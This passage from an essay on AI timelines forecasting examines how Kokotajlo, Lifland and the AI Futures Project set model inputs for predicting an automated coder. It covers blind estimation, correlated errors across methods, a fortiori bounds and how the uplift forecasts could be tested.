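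Alexander has the stronger argument about the input that mattered most, though the reader is right that Cotra had other choices. Her remark about thinking and talking settles nothing, because people can change their minds without any new events either by working out more of what they already believe or by drifting towards their colleagues' opinions. An observer can't tell which happened unless someone recorded the inputs before anybody knew the result.

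A related dispute concerns *AI 2027*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and had read many drafts, argued that the published timelines model had little to do with why anyone involved believed what they did. Habryka compared it to a rough estimate that a writer makes halfway through a blog post to check that an idea isn't crazy. Another participant had found that most people outside AI research were very surprised to hear this because they assumed the models had generated the story.

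Kokotajlo and Lifland then tried to reconstruct what had happened. They had set the scenario in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median at the time, based on general arguments and a very crude early version of one of the models. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028, but they left the scenario alone because rewriting it would have taken a long time and changed none of its lessons. They did use the forecasts of computing power directly in the story. Kokotajlo thought Habryka's account was partly right but understated the models' role. He said they would have rewritten the scenario if the timelines model had made 2027 look implausible.

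In the AXRP interview, Lifland likewise describes the timelines forecast as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. He has estimated that it received about 5% as much work as the scenario. The work did affect the authors' own forecasts. Lifland says his median for broadly superhuman AI was around 2031 after it, compared with the mid-2030s a year before publication. But the forecast was a weak check on the scenario's date, because the authors would have acted only on a very different result. Readers who took the model as independent support for 2027 were counting Kokotajlo's judgement twice.

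### Setting inputs blind

Lifland tried to prevent this for the input that controls how quickly the time horizon's doubling time shrinks. Before he knew what his answers would imply for that input, he estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be. In the AXRP interview, he explains his intuition that an AI must learn many separate skills to go from one-minute to five-minute tasks, whereas going from 100-year to 500-year tasks mostly requires slight improvements in planning and noticing its own mistakes, which it would already do very well.

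Estimating first prevented him from choosing his answers to get a particular date, but the final number was not entirely blind. His answers did not fit the model's simple curve, so he had to decide how to compromise. He also gave some weight to how well the curve matched past data. This seemed to him a little like cheating, because his belief that time horizons will eventually become infinite doesn't depend much on the past trend.

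Blind estimates also don't prevent forecasters from knowing which way an input moves the result. Anybody who has worked on timelines for years knows that a longer doubling time means a later date. They may not know whether raising the doubling time from five months to six will delay the date by three months or thirty, but someone who wants a late date can still bias every input in that direction. The harder a model is to calculate mentally, the less precisely they can aim for a particular date. Blind estimates are possible only because people have difficulty working out what their beliefs imply.

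### Three methods with one answer

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project had three ways to estimate how capable an AI must be to count as an automated coder. Two extended the trends in coding uplift and time horizons. The third extended the relation between a company's AI capabilities and its yearly revenue, which required guessing how much the leading company would be earning when it had an automated coder. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The group expected revenue growth to slow soon, so it used five- to sevenfold a year.

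With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three gave nearly the same date. The agreement struck him, and he took it as a reason to be somewhat more confident, because he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied.

Kokotajlo's explanation answers fairly well the suspicion that he chose all three sets of inputs to give the same date. He could have done so if he had known what each set implied, and their agreement would then mean nothing. The argument's second premise, that forecasters can't see the joint implication of their inputs, implies that the outputs were news to him and also that it was harder for him to arrange them.

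The protection is only partial, because Kokotajlo already had a published forecast of mid-2028 from April and knew which way each input would move the result. He and his colleagues acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his own uplift inputs, and Kokotajlo had lengthened his doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland. If those results influenced Lifland's sense of how fast uplift was growing, they could have influenced Kokotajlo's number too, though nobody has shown that this happened.

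Even perfectly blind inputs would leave a larger problem, because the three methods have much in common. One person guessed the inputs for all of them, and someone who overestimates the pace of AI will probably overestimate uplift, time horizons and revenue alike. All three methods also use the same large model. Each sets one unknown in it, the level of capability at which AI can do all the coding, and leaves most of the rest unchanged. The same projections of computing power and staff, which the group had not updated since December, then determine when AI will reach that level. The estimate of present uplift also enters the model whichever method is used.

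Such overlap sharply reduces what several methods are worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources whose errors are correlated carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If n sources are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent sources is

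n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

| Correlation between errors | 3 methods are worth | 100 methods are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.9, adding 97 more methods would help less than finding a single independent one.

Kokotajlo's argument, though, was about agreement. Suppose the three dates fell within six months of each other, the methods were independent, and their errors followed a bell curve. If each method had a typical error of two years, the dates would agree this closely about 1.7% of the time. If the typical error were only six months, they would agree this closely about 24% of the time. Close agreement would therefore be strong evidence for the smaller error, favouring it by about 14 to one.

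Now suppose that each date contains an error of about two years that all three methods share, plus a separate error of about six months. The shared error moves all three dates by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the gaps between them. The dates fall within six months of each other 24% of the time, as often as when the methods are accurate. Agreement can therefore show that the separate errors are small, but it can't show whether the methods share a large error.

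Ruling out large separate errors is still useful. For example, if Kokotajlo had badly misjudged the time horizon an automated coder needs, the time horizon date would probably have differed clearly from the other two. Some experimental evidence also supports using several methods. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) found in *Assessing dependence* that when people estimate how strongly two quantities are correlated, averaging one person's answers from several methods can improve on the separate answers. Kokotajlo himself updated only modestly, taking the model's date, narrowing his uncertainty slightly and moving one month earlier.

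The one-month change came from a fourth comparison, with the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario. This comparison gave a date of mid-2027, or early 2028 if progress had been nearer 60% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo noted that this was also close to the other dates. It contains more new evidence than they do, because it uses measurements of what had happened since April 2025. But the scenario's original date was Kokotajlo's own median, so the comparison adjusts his earlier direct judgement for the measured pace of progress.

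Three months later, METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic undermined an assumption that all the methods shared about how much AI was already speeding up AI research. The forecasts moved together, and their agreement in August had not indicated that this could happen.

### When an output deserves weight

An output can raise a forecast only as far as the forecaster believes the assumptions all at once. This is a demanding condition for a model with exact inputs, but forecasters can often meet it by replacing each input with a cautious limit. Suppose someone doubts Kokotajlo's numbers but is confident that uplift is now at least 1.2x, that the doubling time is at most eight months and won't lengthen, and that the automated coder needs at most 32x. The wait is then at most

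8 × log₂(31/0.2) ≈ 58 months,

which means mid-2031. If they are 80% sure that all these limits hold, they should give at least 80% to an automated coder by then. *Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991) includes arguments of this kind, called *a fortiori* arguments, among the legitimate uses of a model that nobody has validated. They work because every assumption leans against the conclusion. Thomas Kwa's small model has some of this strength, since he made several of its assumptions conservative and it still gave 2032.

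A forecaster should also be willing to move in either direction. Consider again the person who gave 15% to an automated coder before 2029 and thought the model had a 25% chance of giving an early date. If an early date would take them to 45%, a late one has to take them down to 5%, because

0.25 × 45% + 0.75 × 5% = 15%.

A forecaster who would accept an early date from the model but dismiss a late one is using it only to confirm what they want to believe. They can easily notice this if they take a minute to write down, before running the model, how they would respond to each date.

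How much weight the model's output should get relative to a direct judgement depends on whether the judgement draws on anything the model leaves out. A judgement based on the same beliefs as the inputs should get no weight, but if it draws on separate experience, both it and the output deserve some. Kokotajlo's worry about reinforcement learning was a separate consideration, because he could say what the model had missed and why it would cause a delay. Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes was harder for both him and his readers to assess.

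For models meant to predict, *Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* recommends that confidence grow with the number and variety of tests that the predictions survive. Forecasters can start testing a timelines model years before the final date it predicts. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the small uplift model implies an uplift of 3x in January 2027 and 5x in June. With a doubling time of 12 months, which would put the automated coder in late 2030, it implies 2.3x in January and 2.8x in June. The two forecasts will be easy to tell apart by the summer if anyone can measure uplift well enough. In August 2026, the available estimates of present uplift ranged from 1.04x to 4x, which is wider than the gap between the two forecasts for June.
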